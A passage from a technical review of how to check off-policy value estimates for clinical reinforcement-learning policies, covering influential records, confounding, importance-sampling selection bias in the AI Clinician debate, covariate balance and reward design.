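If some transitions exceed it, a clinician judges whether each one is typical, meaning that the treatment would probably take such a patient to the recorded next state. If all are typical, researchers can have some confidence in the estimate. Otherwise, they can reject the estimate, remove the suspect transitions and recalculate, or limit their conclusions to patients whose estimates do not rely on those transitions. Several consecutive steps of one patient's course are often influential together because they all lead to the same reward, so the clinician needs to see only one of them.

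Researchers can reach the third verdict without a clinician. After an influential transition, the policy recommends a treatment for the patient's new state. If no similar patient received that treatment, the course has reached a dead end, and Gottesman and colleagues conclude that the data cannot be used to evaluate the policy. Because the estimate depends heavily on this unsupported action, researchers can also use the dead end to identify what data they lack.

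This check matters because the averaging form of FQE assigns dead ends a future value of zero by default. No reward in the researchers' own hospital study was above zero, so a policy could score well by leading patients to dead ends. The check does not work with importance sampling, which removes whole patient courses, or with a linear form of FQE, which has no set of similar patients to search.

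### Four simulated cancer datasets

Gottesman and colleagues first tried the method on a simulator of tumour growth, where they could calculate the true value of a policy. The policy gave chemotherapy for 15 months and then none until month 30. They evaluated this policy on four datasets.

| Dataset | Error in the estimated value | Flagged transitions | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many patients, predictable responses | Under 1% | None | Appears reliable |
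| Fewer patients, predictable responses | 38% | A sequence that ends in a dead end | Cannot be evaluated |
| Slightly random responses | 8% | Several, close to the expected course | A clinician would accept them |
| More random responses | 23% | Extreme outliers | A clinician would reject them |

The verdicts match the errors, but four chosen examples cannot show how often the method would be wrong. The last two verdicts are also the researchers' predictions of what a clinician would say. The simulated doctors chose at random 30% of the time and otherwise followed the evaluated policy. If a policy recommended unusual doses, the records would contain far fewer relevant patients.

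### A faulty blood pressure reading

The hospital study concerned intensive care patients with acutely low blood pressure. Gottesman and colleagues selected 1,733 stays from MIMIC-III with at least seven mean arterial pressure (MAP) readings of 65 mmHg or lower. They used 346 of these to learn a policy and another 346, containing 6,863 transitions, to evaluate it. The policy recommended the combination of fluid and vasopressor that doctors had most often given to the 50 most similar patients. The reward rose from −1 at a MAP of 40 to 0 at 65, but reached 0 at 55 if the patient was passing enough urine.

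Six transitions exceeded the threshold. One of them, with an influence of 29%, began with a steep fall in blood pressure that nobody treated. Yet the patient was alert, with normal urine output and a stable pressure before and after the fall. An intensive-care doctor working with the team concluded that the reading was either a measurement error or a brief dip of no clinical importance. When the researchers replaced the reading with the last normal one, 80 mmHg, and repeated the analysis, the transition no longer exceeded the threshold.

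The researchers' data preparation helps explain how one reading could matter so much. Each state contained the lowest blood pressure since the previous decision, so a false low reading would replace any number of normal ones. They also added a decision point whenever the MAP fell below 60 with no other decision within an hour. The false reading may therefore have created the decision at which doctors appeared to do nothing. In the algorithm's data, the patient appeared to recover from dangerously low pressure without treatment.

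In another flagged transition, a patient's consciousness and blood pressure suddenly worsened, but treatment appeared to start only at the next step. The doctor attributed the delay to a wrong time in the record. After the researchers moved two fluid treatments one step earlier, this transition also fell below the threshold. They show the other four flagged transitions, two of them from the same patient, but don't report the doctor's judgement of them.

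The study is good evidence that influence analysis can help researchers find bad data. It is weaker evidence that the final estimate was more accurate, because the true value is unknown and Gottesman and colleagues do not report how much the corrections changed the estimate. They corrected only errors that affected this policy, and similar errors elsewhere in the data could distort the estimated value of the next policy. After finding one false reading, researchers could search every patient's record for isolated drops in pressure.

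### Different estimators flag different patients

A patient's influence on the estimated value depends partly on the evaluation method. When Gottesman and colleagues applied three forms of importance sampling to the same simulated cancer data, each form gave a different set of five most influential patients.

The woman with pneumonia from the first section shows how large the difference can be. She survived, and her importance weight was 40. Suppose she is one of 101 patients whose weights add up to 101, and that ordinary and weighted importance sampling both estimate the policy's value at 60. Ignoring discounting, removing her changes the ordinary estimate by

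(60 − 40 × 100) / 100 = −39.4

and the weighted estimate by

40 / (101 − 40) × (60 − 100) ≈ −26.2.

Her normalised influence is 66% in one case and 44% in the other. With FQE, which pools each of her steps with those of similar patients, her transitions might all stay below 5%. Finding no overly influential data with one estimator is therefore only weak evidence that there is none with another.

### Groups of similar errors

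Removing one record at a time can miss errors that occur together. In the heart-surgery state of the previous section, all six patients who received the recommended treatment survived. If each contributes +100 to the average, removing any one leaves it at 100, so each has an influence of zero. The estimate looks stable even though it depends on only six records. Two identical recording errors can also go unnoticed, because removing one leaves the other in place.

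Statisticians call this masking. *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (Huang, Burt and colleagues, 2024) studies it in a linear regression with ten outliers among 1,000 ordinary points. Dropping all ten outliers changed the slope from 0.52 to −0.99. Methods that add up the effects of single removals selected a mix of outliers and ordinary points and missed the reversal. *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* (2020) reports that removing less than 1% of the sample can also reverse some prominent published findings in economics, even when the standard errors are small.

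Researchers cannot test every group of records, because the 6,863 transitions in the hypotension study form about 23.5 million pairs and 54 billion triples. A practical alternative is to remove the most influential record, rerun the analysis and repeat, which found all ten outliers in the regression example. But it would never select the six heart-surgery patients, because removing any one of them changes nothing. For such cases, researchers could remove whole groups that share a feature, such as everyone who received a rare dose. Removing all six patients at once would reveal a dead end.

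Small errors spread over many records can also distort a policy's estimated value. Lobo, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Off-Policy Policy Evaluation Methods*, altered 3–5% of the recorded states in an HIV simulator and produced errors of more than 340% in the estimate. They chose the alterations to maximize the error, so ordinary recording errors would usually have less effect.

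### When the clinician can explain anything

A clinician who reviews a flagged record knows that something about it is suspicious and can often think of a reason to keep or discard it. Tang and Wiens (2023) warn in *Counterfactual-Augmented Importance Sampling for Semi-Offline Policy Evaluation* that expert review of a policy's recommendations may suffer from confirmation bias. Review of flagged records could have the same problem. The doctor in the hypotension study had two explanations for the low reading, and both justified correcting it.

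An unusual outcome may also be real. If a drug occasionally causes a fatal reaction, a clinician may correctly call such a death atypical, but removing it would make the policy look safer than it is. Researchers could reduce these problems by mixing flagged records with ordinary ones and asking several clinicians to judge them, without telling them which records were flagged or how each would affect the estimate. The same precaution would help when clinicians review charts of simulated courses.

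### Confounding without outliers

Unmeasured confounding may bias a policy's estimated value without making any patient look unusual. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which treatment has no effect. For a numerical version, suppose that half of patients have an unrecorded trait that guarantees survival, and the other half die whatever their doctors do. At each of three steps, doctors treat patients in the first group with probability 2/3 and those in the second with probability 1/3.

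Of 5,400 patients, about 900 will receive treatment at all three steps, and 800 of these will survive. Weighted importance sampling therefore estimates survival at 89% for always treating and 11% for never treating, although the true figure for both is 50%. Removing any one patient changes the 89% by at most 0.1 percentage points. A larger database would make each patient's influence smaller but would not reduce the error.

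Namkoong and colleagues calculate worst-case limits on a policy's value, assuming that an unrecorded factor can multiply the odds of a doctor choosing one treatment over another by at most Γ. They then find the Γ at which one policy no longer reliably beats another. In a sepsis simulation, unrecorded illnesses affected the first decision about antibiotics, with a true Γ of 5. The method could confirm the benefit of antibiotics up to a Γ of 5.6.

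That result assumes that confounding affects only one known decision. Doctors adjust vasopressors repeatedly and may use unrecorded information each time. In the example above, where Γ is 4, three decisions were enough to make a useless treatment look like a cure. Researchers also can't determine the right value of Γ from the records, so they have to choose it with the help of doctors who make these decisions.

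### Adding clinicians' predictions to the records

Clinicians can also supply missing information by predicting what would have happened if a patient had received a different treatment. Tang and Wiens call these predictions *counterfactual annotations* and use them to improve the estimate of a policy's value.

Adding the predictions to the data as new patients can cause an error even when the predictions are correct. Suppose the data contain two patients, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of 0 whatever treatment they receive, so every policy has a value of 0.5. A clinician correctly predicts that the first patient would also have had a reward of 1 on another treatment. Adding this prediction as a third patient can raise the estimate to 2/3, because the data now contain two patients with a reward of 1 and only one with a reward of 0. Tang and Wiens avoid this by dividing each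 patient's weight between the actual outcome and the predictions for that patient.

Tang and Wiens tested the method on sets of 1,000 simulated sepsis stays. The typical error fell from 0.113 without annotations to 0.013 with ideal ones, and the effective sample size rose from 77 to 994. But an ideal annotation predicts how the patient would do if the new policy also made all the later decisions, and they concede that clinicians may be unable to predict this. When the annotations instead predicted outcomes under the doctors' usual care afterwards, the error was 0.070, or 0.028 after a correction based on an estimated patient model. These results also assume a prediction for every untried treatment at every step, which would mean about 103,000 predictions for the hypotension study, with its 16 possible treatments.

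#### When the predictions are wrong

Inaccurate predictions can make an estimate worse than it would be without any predictions. *CANDOR* (Mandyam, Tang and colleagues, 2024) compared three ways of using predictions in problems with a single decision. The most robust was to use them only in a model of expected rewards, and then correct that model with real patients' outcomes.

Suppose clinicians predict 90% survival on a treatment whose true survival rate is 80%, and doctors gave it to one in ten similar patients. The estimate starts at 90%. Survival among the treated patients is on average 10 percentage points lower than predicted, and each of them counts ten times because only one in ten received the treatment. The average correction is 0.1 × 10 × (−10), or −10 points, which brings the estimate down to 80% on average.

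If doctors never gave the treatment, the records contain no outcomes that could correct the prediction, and the estimate stays at 90%. So the method's guarantee doesn't cover the treatments for which predictions would be most useful. The guarantee also assumes that the behaviour policy is known, as does the rule of copying doctors where records are few.

Language models could make annotations cheaper. *APRIL* (Mandyam, Limaye and colleagues, 2025) used five models to predict patients' potassium or sodium levels after different doses. The predictions helped most when the new policy differed greatly from past practice, and adding more stopped helping beyond a certain number. This was a favourable test, because the result arrives within hours and doctors understand the usual response well, whereas evaluating a sepsis policy may require predicting survival 90 days later. The method also lacked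 *CANDOR*'s correction from real outcomes, so errors in the predictions could pass into the estimate.

#### Which predictions to collect

Xiang, Eshragh and colleagues (2026), in *Budgeted Multi-Source Counterfactual Annotation for Off-Policy Evaluation*, worked out when a prediction is worth collecting, again for a single decision and with *CANDOR*'s correction. Let n be the number of real patients who received a treatment in some state, b the share of patients there who received it, and σ² the variance of their outcomes. Predictions have an average error ε and an extra variance Δ. Considering that treatment alone, the first prediction does no harm if

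ε² ≤ (1 − b) × [σ² × (n + 1) / n − Δ].

The six patients were about 1% of those in the heart-surgery state. If true survival on their treatment is 80%, σ² is 0.16. If predictions also vary as much as real outcomes, the formula implies that the first prediction helps even when clinicians are wrong by 40 percentage points on average. Further analysis by Xiang and colleagues implies that, with an average error of 20 points, three predictions would be best and more would start to add error. With an average error below about 11 points, every additional prediction would help.

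Choosing predictions in this way reduced the mean squared error by 21% in a synthetic clinical problem and by 11% in an education problem with annotations from language models, compared with using no annotations. The typical size of an error fell by about 11% and 6%, respectively. To apply the rule, researchers first need a pilot study that measures how wrong each source of predictions tends to be. They can't measure this for a treatment that no patient has received, because they have no outcomes to compare with the predictions.

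## Does it count as evidence that patients did better when doctors matched the policy?

If a policy gives good advice, patients whose doctors happened to follow it should do better than other patients. Komorowski and colleagues reported this pattern for the AI Clinician, and other researchers have graphed it for their own policies. But doctors choose treatments according to how ill a patient is, so the patients who received the recommended treatment may have had a better chance of survival from the start. Importance sampling is meant to correct for this, but it discards most of the records.

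### Measuring agreement

*From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* reports several measures of agreement. The simplest is the match rate, the share of decisions in which the policy recommends what the doctor did. Another is the average probability that the policy gives to the doctor's choice. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares all the probabilities at once. In one common form it is

D = Σ b(a) × ln [b(a) / π(a)],

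where b(a) is the doctors' probability of choosing treatment a in some state, π(a) is the policy's probability, and the sum runs over all treatments. D is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical.

Match rate and divergence can rank policies differently. Suppose that for patients in a given state, doctors choose treatment A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%. A policy that copies these probabilities has a divergence of zero, but its random choice matches the doctor's only 46% of the time (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²). A policy that always picks A matches 60% of the time, although its divergence is infinite because it never gives B or C. No policy that sees only the state can match more than 60% of these decisions, so a match rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often doctors agree with each other.

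*Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea* (Lee, Tang and colleagues, 2025) compared how often a policy disagreed with doctors with how often doctors disagreed with each other. The policy decides each day whether to give a loop diuretic, a drug that removes excess fluid, to hospital patients who needed oxygen on admission. It disagreed with doctors in 21.2% of decisions, while doctors disagreed with each other in an estimated 22.9%.

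High agreement cannot show that a policy improves on current care, because a policy identical to the doctors' has exactly the doctors' value. It does not guarantee safety either. In Ren and Liao's audit, MedDT, the model that imitated doctors' doses most closely, still cut treatment as lactate rose. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* compared two methods. The one with the higher match rate (68.7%, against 64.2%) had an estimated value slightly below the doctors', while the other's was slightly above. This is only weak evidence for the second method, because both estimates come directly from the methods' own Q-values. The second method also had the lower KL divergence, so which policy is closer to the doctors' depends on the measure used.

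The more often a policy disagrees with what doctors did, the fewer patients were treated as it recommends, so there are fewer outcomes from which to estimate the effect of following its advice.

### The graph with its lowest point at zero

Studies often present this evidence by plotting mortality against the difference between the dose a patient received and the dose the policy recommended. The argument is that if the policy is good, mortality should be lowest where the difference is zero and rise on both sides, forming a U-shaped curve. The AI Clinician's graphs for the eRI hospitals have this shape for both fluid and vasopressor.

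Doctors gave a vasopressor dose very close to the recommended one 58% of the time. But they gave no vasopressor 83% of the time, and the policy recommended none 70% of the time, so both doses must have been zero at least 53% of the time. That accounts for roughly nine out of ten matches, or more. Patients who need no vasopressor are usually less ill, so low mortality among them is no surprise.

The graphs also average each patient's difference from the policy over the whole stay, so a patient who received far less than the policy recommended at first and far more later can average zero and be counted as someone whose doctors followed it.

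Gottesman and colleagues tested this kind of graph in their 2018 sepsis study. Their learned policy produced the expected U, but so did a policy that chooses doses at random and one that never treats anyone. For vasopressors, the three curves were indistinguishable.

For the policy that never treats, the difference between the given and recommended doses is just the given dose, and doctors give higher doses to sicker patients. An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a drug does nothing, 10% of mild cases and 40% of severe cases die, and doctors give the drug mainly to severe cases.

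| | No drug | High dose |
|---|---|---|
| 100 mild cases | 80 patients, 8 deaths | 20 patients, 2 deaths |
| 100 severe cases | 20 patients, 8 deaths | 80 patients, 32 deaths |
| All 200 | 100 patients, 16 deaths | 100 patients, 34 deaths |

The choice of treatment makes no difference to any patient, but mortality is 16% among those whose care matched the policy of never treating and 34% among the others. The policy therefore seems to halve the death rate.

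The random policy's curve looks similar because researchers usually base the dose levels on quartiles. Most doses are small and a few are very large, so the typical dose in every level except the top one is close to zero on the graph's scale. For example, recommending 30 ml of fluid instead of none barely moves a patient on an axis that extends more than a litre in each direction. A policy's graph looks almost the same as the graph for never treating unless the policy recommends the top level.

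A sensible policy can also put sick patients on the other side of the U. If it recommends the top dose mainly in severe illness, most patients who received much less than it recommended will be severely ill, and many of them will die regardless of which dose was right.

Gottesman and colleagues considered using levels of equal width over a narrower range of doses. Nearly all patients would then fall into the lowest few levels, with very few severe cases in the others. Gottesman and colleagues recommend avoiding such graphs. Researchers who still want to publish one could at least add the curves for random treatment and no treatment. Readers could then see how much of the U appears even without good advice.

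### Importance sampling as weighted matching

Importance sampling also relies on patients whose treatment matched the policy, but it gives them unequal weights. For N patients, the estimated value of a policy is

V = (1/N) Σ wₙRₙ, with wₙ = Π π(aₜ | sₜ) / b(aₜ | sₜ).

Here Rₙ is the total reward of patient n, and the product runs over the steps of that patient's stay.

If the policy recommends a single treatment in each state, only patients whose treatment matched it at every step get any weight. Each matching patient's weight is 1 divided by the probability that doctors would have chosen all those treatments. Patients who received unusual care for their condition therefore count for more, because they stand in for similar patients who were treated differently.

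In the example above, doctors left 80% of mild cases and 20% of severe cases untreated. Under the policy of never treating, each untreated mild case therefore has a weight of 1.25 and each untreated severe case a weight of 5. The weighted number of deaths is 8 × 1.25 + 8 × 5 = 50 out of 200, or 25%, which is correct.

That correction works only if the state includes the severity of illness. Without severity, the records show only that doctors left half of all patients untreated. Every untreated patient then gets a weight of 2, and estimated mortality is 32 out of 200, or 16%, the same misleading figure as in the unweighted comparison.

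### How few patients remain

Even a policy that agrees with doctors fairly often will match few patients from start to finish. At 70% agreement per step, and treating the steps as independent, the chance of matching throughout an average stay of 13 steps is

0.7¹³ ≈ 0.0097.

In the sepsis cohort of 19,275 patients that Gottesman and colleagues used, this would leave about 190. The chance that a patient's treatment matches the policy throughout falls from 34% for a stay of three steps to 0.08% for one of 20, so the patients who remain will mostly be those who recovered or died quickly. Giving long stays larger weights corrects for this in principle, but there may be no matching long stays to weight.

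Gottesman and colleagues evaluated their learned policy on 3,855 test patients, and on average only 25 had a weight above zero. Those patients' stays averaged 3.7 steps, compared with 13 in the whole cohort. They also tested a policy that always recommends the treatment doctors gave most often in each state, which is about as close to the doctors' behavior as a policy with one recommendation per state can be. Under that policy, 167 patients had a weight above zero, and their stays averaged six steps.

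Counting patients with a weight above zero is one definition of *effective sample size*. A more common one also takes account of how unequal the weights are:

ESS = (Σ wₙ)² / Σ wₙ².

The ESS equals the number of patients if all the weights are equal, and is close to 1 if one patient has nearly all the weight. In the earlier example, the woman with pneumonia had a weight of 40, and the weights of all 101 patients added up to 101. If the other 100 patients share the rest equally, each has a weight of 0.61, and the ESS is 101² / (40² + 100 × 0.61²), or about 6. An estimate from these 101 patients is roughly as uncertain as one from six patients with equal weights.

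The two definitions differ most for softened policies. The softened AI Clinician divides 1% of its probability equally among the 24 dose combinations it does not recommend, so each gets about 0.04%. If doctors were equally likely to give the recommended dose and some other dose, a single disagreement would still make a patient's weight about 2,400 times smaller than agreement would. Softening therefore gives every patient in the cohort a weight above zero but adds almost no information.

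#### What a larger effective sample costs

The effective sample can be small even when each patient has few decisions. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, the stroke registry study, had only two decisions per patient and six possible treatments, but doctors chose the most common treatment 35 times as often as the rarest. The effective sample size was 0.21% of 44,894 patients, or about 94. The study's threshold was 48 times higher, so the study relied on FQE instead.

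Lee and colleagues got a much larger effective sample size by having their policy copy doctors in some situations. They grouped patients into 60 states. In 36 of these, according to their model, the choice of treatment hardly affected the outcome, so the policy uses the doctors' own treatment probabilities. Those states then contribute a factor of 1 to a patient's weight whatever the doctor did, so a disagreement there no longer removes the patient. On 6,805 test stays the effective sample size was 3,168. When they removed the copying, no candidate policy reached their minimum effective sample size of 10% of the validation data.

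A policy that mostly defers to doctors has fewer chances to improve care. This policy would have changed the treatment in 3,858 of 53,591 daily test records, about 7%. It was estimated to lower mortality from 6.2% to 5.7%, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference just included zero.

The estimated benefit was larger among the 2,152 stays that passed through either of two states where the policy always recommended a diuretic but doctors gave one only about a third of the time. Estimated mortality fell from 3.8% to 2.2%, with an effective sample size of 550. But 2.2% of 550 is only about 12 deaths, so the estimate is less reliable than the sample size suggests. Patients in these two states were slightly older than average and had mildly impaired kidneys, which may explain why doctors often withheld the drug. If doctors withheld it from the frailest of these patients for reasons that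 the state does not record, the patients whose treatment matched the policy were healthier, and at least part of the estimated benefit comes from that difference rather than from the drug.

The language-model policy in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* uses a milder form of deference: it chooses only among treatments drawn at random from a model that imitates doctors. A treatment must be proposed before it can be chosen, so with N proposals, the policy can make it at most N times as likely as it is under the imitating model. If that model imitates doctors accurately, this limits each factor in the weight. The product of these factors can still grow very large. Even with two proposals per step, the limit after 13 steps is 2¹³, or 8,192.

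Gottesman and colleagues likewise suggest evaluating policies that assign some probability to each of several treatments. Doctors would then see a range of options and use their own judgement to choose, though how they respond to such advice is a separate question.

### The policy of giving no drugs

The AI Clinician paper graphed the estimated values of four policies across 500 models: the doctors' policy, the AI Clinician, random treatment, and a "zero-drug" policy that never gives fluid or vasopressor. In a 2019 critique, Jeter and colleagues pointed out that the zero-drug policy outscored the doctors in most of the models. Few clinicians would withhold both treatments from every septic patient, so Jeter and colleagues took this result as a reason to doubt the evaluation method, and therefore the AI Clinician's high score.

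Gottesman and colleagues had already found this problem in 2018. They used several versions of importance sampling, and in one of the weighted versions, never treating appeared to beat every other policy, including the doctors'. They attributed this to selection, because the only patients who matched this policy were those who received no fluid or vasopressor at any step, and they had a lower risk of death.

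In their 2019 reply, Komorowski and colleagues give the same explanation: weighted importance sampling discards everyone who received a drug, so it evaluates the zero-drug policy on "the healthiest patients". They argue that this "is obviously not the case" for the AI Clinician, because its recommendations differ greatly from zero-drug and it gives more vasopressor than doctors do. They add that the doctors' policy has the lowest value of the three, even though it is closer to zero-drug than the AI Clinician is. They also say that the AI Clinician would mostly recommend no treatment if a bias towards healthy, untreated patients were prominent.

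The explanation correctly describes which patients remain, but not why the weights failed to correct for it. In the invented example, the weights fully corrected for the good health of untreated patients because a few severe cases had gone untreated and the state identified them. If the correction fails on real data, either the states do not capture how ill patients are or there are too few untreated severe cases to represent the rest. The AI Clinician's estimate uses the same records and states, so it could have the same problems.

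The arguments for an exception are also weak. A policy can benefit from selection without resembling zero-drug, as long as the patients who match it are healthier than their states suggest, and matches with the AI Clinician mostly involved patients who received no vasopressor. The doctors' low score is not a counterexample. Evaluating the doctors' own policy gives every patient a weight of 1, so no selection takes place, however close that policy is to zero-drug.

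The argument about what the AI Clinician would recommend is mistaken because the recommendations came from the transition model, and importance sampling was used only to evaluate policies. A bias in importance sampling would therefore distort the policy's estimated value and the choice of the best of 500 candidates, but it would not push any individual recommendation towards "no treatment". Testing the chosen policy on different hospitals corrects for the possibility that it scored well by chance, but not for a bias common to both sets of records.

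None of this proves that the AI Clinician's value is too high, or by how much. Zero-drug is an extreme policy, and the patients whose treatment matched the AI Clinician's will include some who were seriously ill and received drugs. But the reply includes a concession that weakens the case for the AI Clinician: on these data, weighted importance sampling can rank a policy above the doctors merely because of which patients it keeps. A high score from the same method is then poor evidence unless researchers also show that the patients behind it were as ill as everyone else. The reply's discussion of the zero-drug policy compares doses but doesn't compare how ill the patients were.

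### Does weighting make the patients comparable?

Researchers who study treatment effects outside reinforcement learning routinely check for *covariate balance*, which means that groups of patients who received different treatments have similar ages, blood pressures and laboratory values after weighting. A lack of balance is a warning that the weights may be wrong. Balance does not prove that the estimate is sound, since the groups may still differ in something nobody recorded.

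Spear, Pope and Sebire (2026), in *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes*, applied the check to the usual sepsis data, with 25 dose combinations and up to 18 four-hour steps. They trained a model to predict doctors' choices and used it to calculate the weights. Then they compared patients who had received different sequences of treatments. For each measurement, they calculated

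M = |μ₁ − μ₂| / √(σ₁²/n + σ₂²/n),

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the weighted averages under two sequences, σ₁² and σ₂² are the variances of the weighted values, and n is the number of patients.

Weighting made the groups more alike for only the first two steps on the test data and the first three on the larger training set. After that, the weighted groups were typically less alike than the unweighted ones. When the researchers considered only fluids, with five dose levels, the improvement lasted four steps on the test data. Shortening the stays sometimes helped a little more.

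The number of possible treatment sequences explains much of this. With 25 treatment combinations at each step, there are 15,625 possible sequences of three steps and 390,625 of four. A typical sepsis cohort from this database has only slightly more than 15,625 patients. Most sequences therefore have one patient or none, and weighting cannot make a group of one patient resemble another group.

#### Steadier weights can hide the problem

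Weighting did seem to improve balance throughout the stay with either of two common methods for controlling extreme weights. *Clipping* sets a maximum weight, and the *Hájek* method divides each weight by an average, much as weighted importance sampling does.

Spear and colleagues show that this appearance is false at later steps. After many steps, the probability of any particular sequence is so small that every patient's weight is clipped to the same maximum, which is the same as not weighting at all. The Hájek method also produces equal weights when hardly any patients share a sequence. The groups no longer look worse after weighting, but only because the weights have no effect. A stable estimate from weighted importance sampling therefore doesn't show that the patients behind it are comparable.

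#### How much the test proves

Spear and colleagues conclude that either existing sepsis studies have a high risk of bias or the usual balance checks cannot assess hospital stays this long. The second possibility deserves more weight than they give it, for two reasons.

One problem is that the sepsis data were judged against a limit taken from a different measure. Researchers often treat values below 0.25 as acceptable, and M was above that. But the 0.25 limit comes from a measure that divides by the standard deviation of patients' values, whereas M divides by the standard error of the difference. Even with perfectly balanced groups, M would average about 0.8 by chance and exceed 0.25 about 80% of the time. Spear and colleagues acknowledge that the limit may not apply to M. It is more informative to look at whether weighting helps at all compared with no weighting.

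The other problem is that, at each step, the test compares patients' current condition, after earlier treatments have had time to act. Patients who have received a vasopressor for twelve hours should have higher blood pressure than patients who have received none, even in a randomised trial, and correct weights would not remove that difference. The paper's mathematical argument wrongly assumes that treatment does not affect how patients' measurements change over time. Some of the later imbalance may therefore be an effect of the drugs, but this cannot explain why the weighted averages became so unstable.

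Measurements from admission avoid this difficulty because later treatment can't change them. For any policy, the weighted patients should have the same average admission lactate and SOFA score as the whole cohort. In the invented example, half of the patients were severe cases. Correct weights for the never-treat policy keep that share at 50%, while weights that ignore severity reduce it to 20%, an error that anyone with a separate record of severity could detect. Running this comparison for both the AI Clinician and the zero-drug policy would directly test whether the selection that Komorowski and colleagues describe affects only one of them.

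## Does the reward measure what treatment did for the patient?

A policy's estimated value is an average of rewards. Even if the patients used to estimate it are comparable, the average is of little use when the reward reflects something other than the effect of treatment. An easy first check is to convert the value back into a death rate and see whether that rate is plausible.

### From value to deaths

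When survival earns +100 and death −100, rearranging the rough formula from Gottesman and colleagues gives the death rate m that a value V implies:

m = ½ × [1 − V / (100 × γ^T)]

With their γ of 0.95, the model's estimate of 70 for the learned policy requires γ^T to be at least 0.70, so stays could average no more than seven steps, or 28 hours, even if every patient survived. (Gottesman and colleagues put the limit at under six steps, but six steps would give a value of 74.) If one patient in ten died, stays would have to average less than three steps.

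The formula assumes that deaths and discharges come at about the same time. When they don't, discounting can reward a policy for postponing deaths. With γ at 0.95, moving a death from the third step to the twentieth raises that patient's total from −86 to −36, a gain of 50. Preventing a death at step 13 raises the total from −51 to +51. Delaying a death by less than three days therefore adds about half as much to the total as preventing one. With the AI Clinician's γ of 0.99, the same delay adds only about a twelfth as much as preventing a death. The timing means little in the AI Clinician anyway, because its code attaches 90-day outcomes to records cut off at 72 hours.

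Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, made a similar conversion. They rebuilt the system on 5,366 sicker patients, of whom 40% died, and equated that death rate with a value of 15 to 20. Their best learned policy had a value of 40, which they converted to a 30% death rate. That conversion ignores discounting. If discounting explains why a 40% death rate gave a value of 15 instead of 20, it shrinks every reward by a quarter, and a value of 40 would mean a death rate of about 23%.

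The values in the safety study by Festor and colleagues are harder to make sense of. They estimated 99.5 for the original AI Clinician and 0 for the doctors. The retrained version scored 90, but its reward included the hazard penalties. The article gives the signs of the rewards for survival and death but not their size. If they were the original +100 and −100, a value of 99.5 without discounting would mean that one patient in 400 dies. With a γ of 0.99, a policy that saved everyone would score only about 87 over 14 steps, and less with hourly steps.

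The doctors' value is just as odd. If deaths and discharges come at similar times, a value of zero means that half of the patients died, whatever the discount. In the original AI Clinician's data, which Festor and colleagues extracted by the same process, 22.5% died, so the doctors should score about 55 without discounting. This should be the easiest value to get right, because evaluating the doctors' own policy requires no reweighting. Either the values are on some other scale or the evaluation went wrong, so the gap of 99.5 points doesn't measure lives saved.

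The narrow spread of the estimates is not reassuring either. Over 2,000 resamplings, both ends of the interquartile range for the AI Clinician were 99.5, as one would expect if nearly all the weight fell on patients who survived.

### Survival or blood pressure?

The AI Clinician is rewarded for a patient's survival at 90 days, but not for maintaining blood pressure. Jeter and colleagues argue that this reward is poorly suited to fluids and vasopressors, which correct low blood pressure over a short period but do not treat the infection, so survival depends on many other things. They believe that a system trained this way cannot learn how doses relate to blood pressure, and may give vasopressors to patients whose pressure is normal. In their reconstruction of the system, the policy recommended no treatment for one patient during several hours when mean arterial pressure was below 65 mmHg.

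Komorowski and colleagues replied that they chose 90-day survival because it is "what matters to patients". Nobody knows the best blood pressure in sepsis, and trials of different targets have found no difference in mortality. They added that treatments which improve blood pressure, urine output or oxygen levels can worsen long-term survival. Doctors already give too much fluid for the sake of "making the numbers look good", and a policy rewarded for those numbers might learn to do the same.

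The trials support survival as the final goal. But they compared one reasonable blood-pressure target with another, so they provide no evidence that a patient can safely spend hours with blood pressure far below both.

Jeter and colleagues also overstate their case. Blood pressure is part of the AI Clinician's state, so its transition model can learn that a dose moves patients to states with higher pressure, and that patients in those states survive more often. The four-hour steps are a bigger obstacle to learning what a dose does. As Jeter and colleagues point out, a patient's pressure can collapse and then recover with a vasopressor within one step, and the summary of that step may show a normal pressure alongside the drug. The model could learn from such records to give the drug to patients who don't need it.

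The practical argument for short-term rewards is that survival is a very noisy measure of a single dose's effect. Suppose the right dose at one step raises 90-day survival from 77% to 78%. A simple comparison would need about 27,000 patients on each dose to detect that reliably, more than the AI Clinician's whole MIMIC-III cohort. If the same dose raises blood pressure by 5 mmHg, and pressures vary between patients with a standard deviation of 15 mmHg, about 140 patients on each dose would be enough. But blood pressure is a useful reward only if raising it helps the patient, and Gottesman and colleagues warn that short-term goals may not track mortality closely.

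There is a way to give early feedback without changing which policy is best. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999 that it works if the extra reward at each step has the form

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where Φ is any score for a state, set to zero when the course ends. Suppose Φ is −20 for a patient in shock and −5 otherwise. A patient who comes out of shock earns about 15 points and loses them if the shock returns. Over a whole course the discounted extra rewards add up to −Φ of the first state, which is the same under every policy, so a policy gains nothing by improving the numbers for a few hours. This can help algorithms that learn by approximation. It would make no difference to one that solves its model exactly, as the AI Clinician's does.

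#### A mixture of goals

Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, trained a policy to decide each hour whether to start vasopressin, a second vasopressor, in patients already receiving norepinephrine. The reward combines death in hospital with lactate, blood pressure, SOFA score and norepinephrine dose, each with its own weight. The team trained the policy on 3,608 patients from five California hospitals and tested it on 10,217 patients from 227 other American hospitals. The policy would have started vasopressin in 87% of the test patients, whereas doctors started it in 31%.

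Some of these rewards may measure the drug's direct effects more than the patient's condition. Vasopressin raises blood pressure directly, and doctors can then give less norepinephrine. The SOFA score counts the norepinephrine dose, so it can fall as well. A patient could improve on three of the five measures within hours because one vasopressor has partly replaced another.

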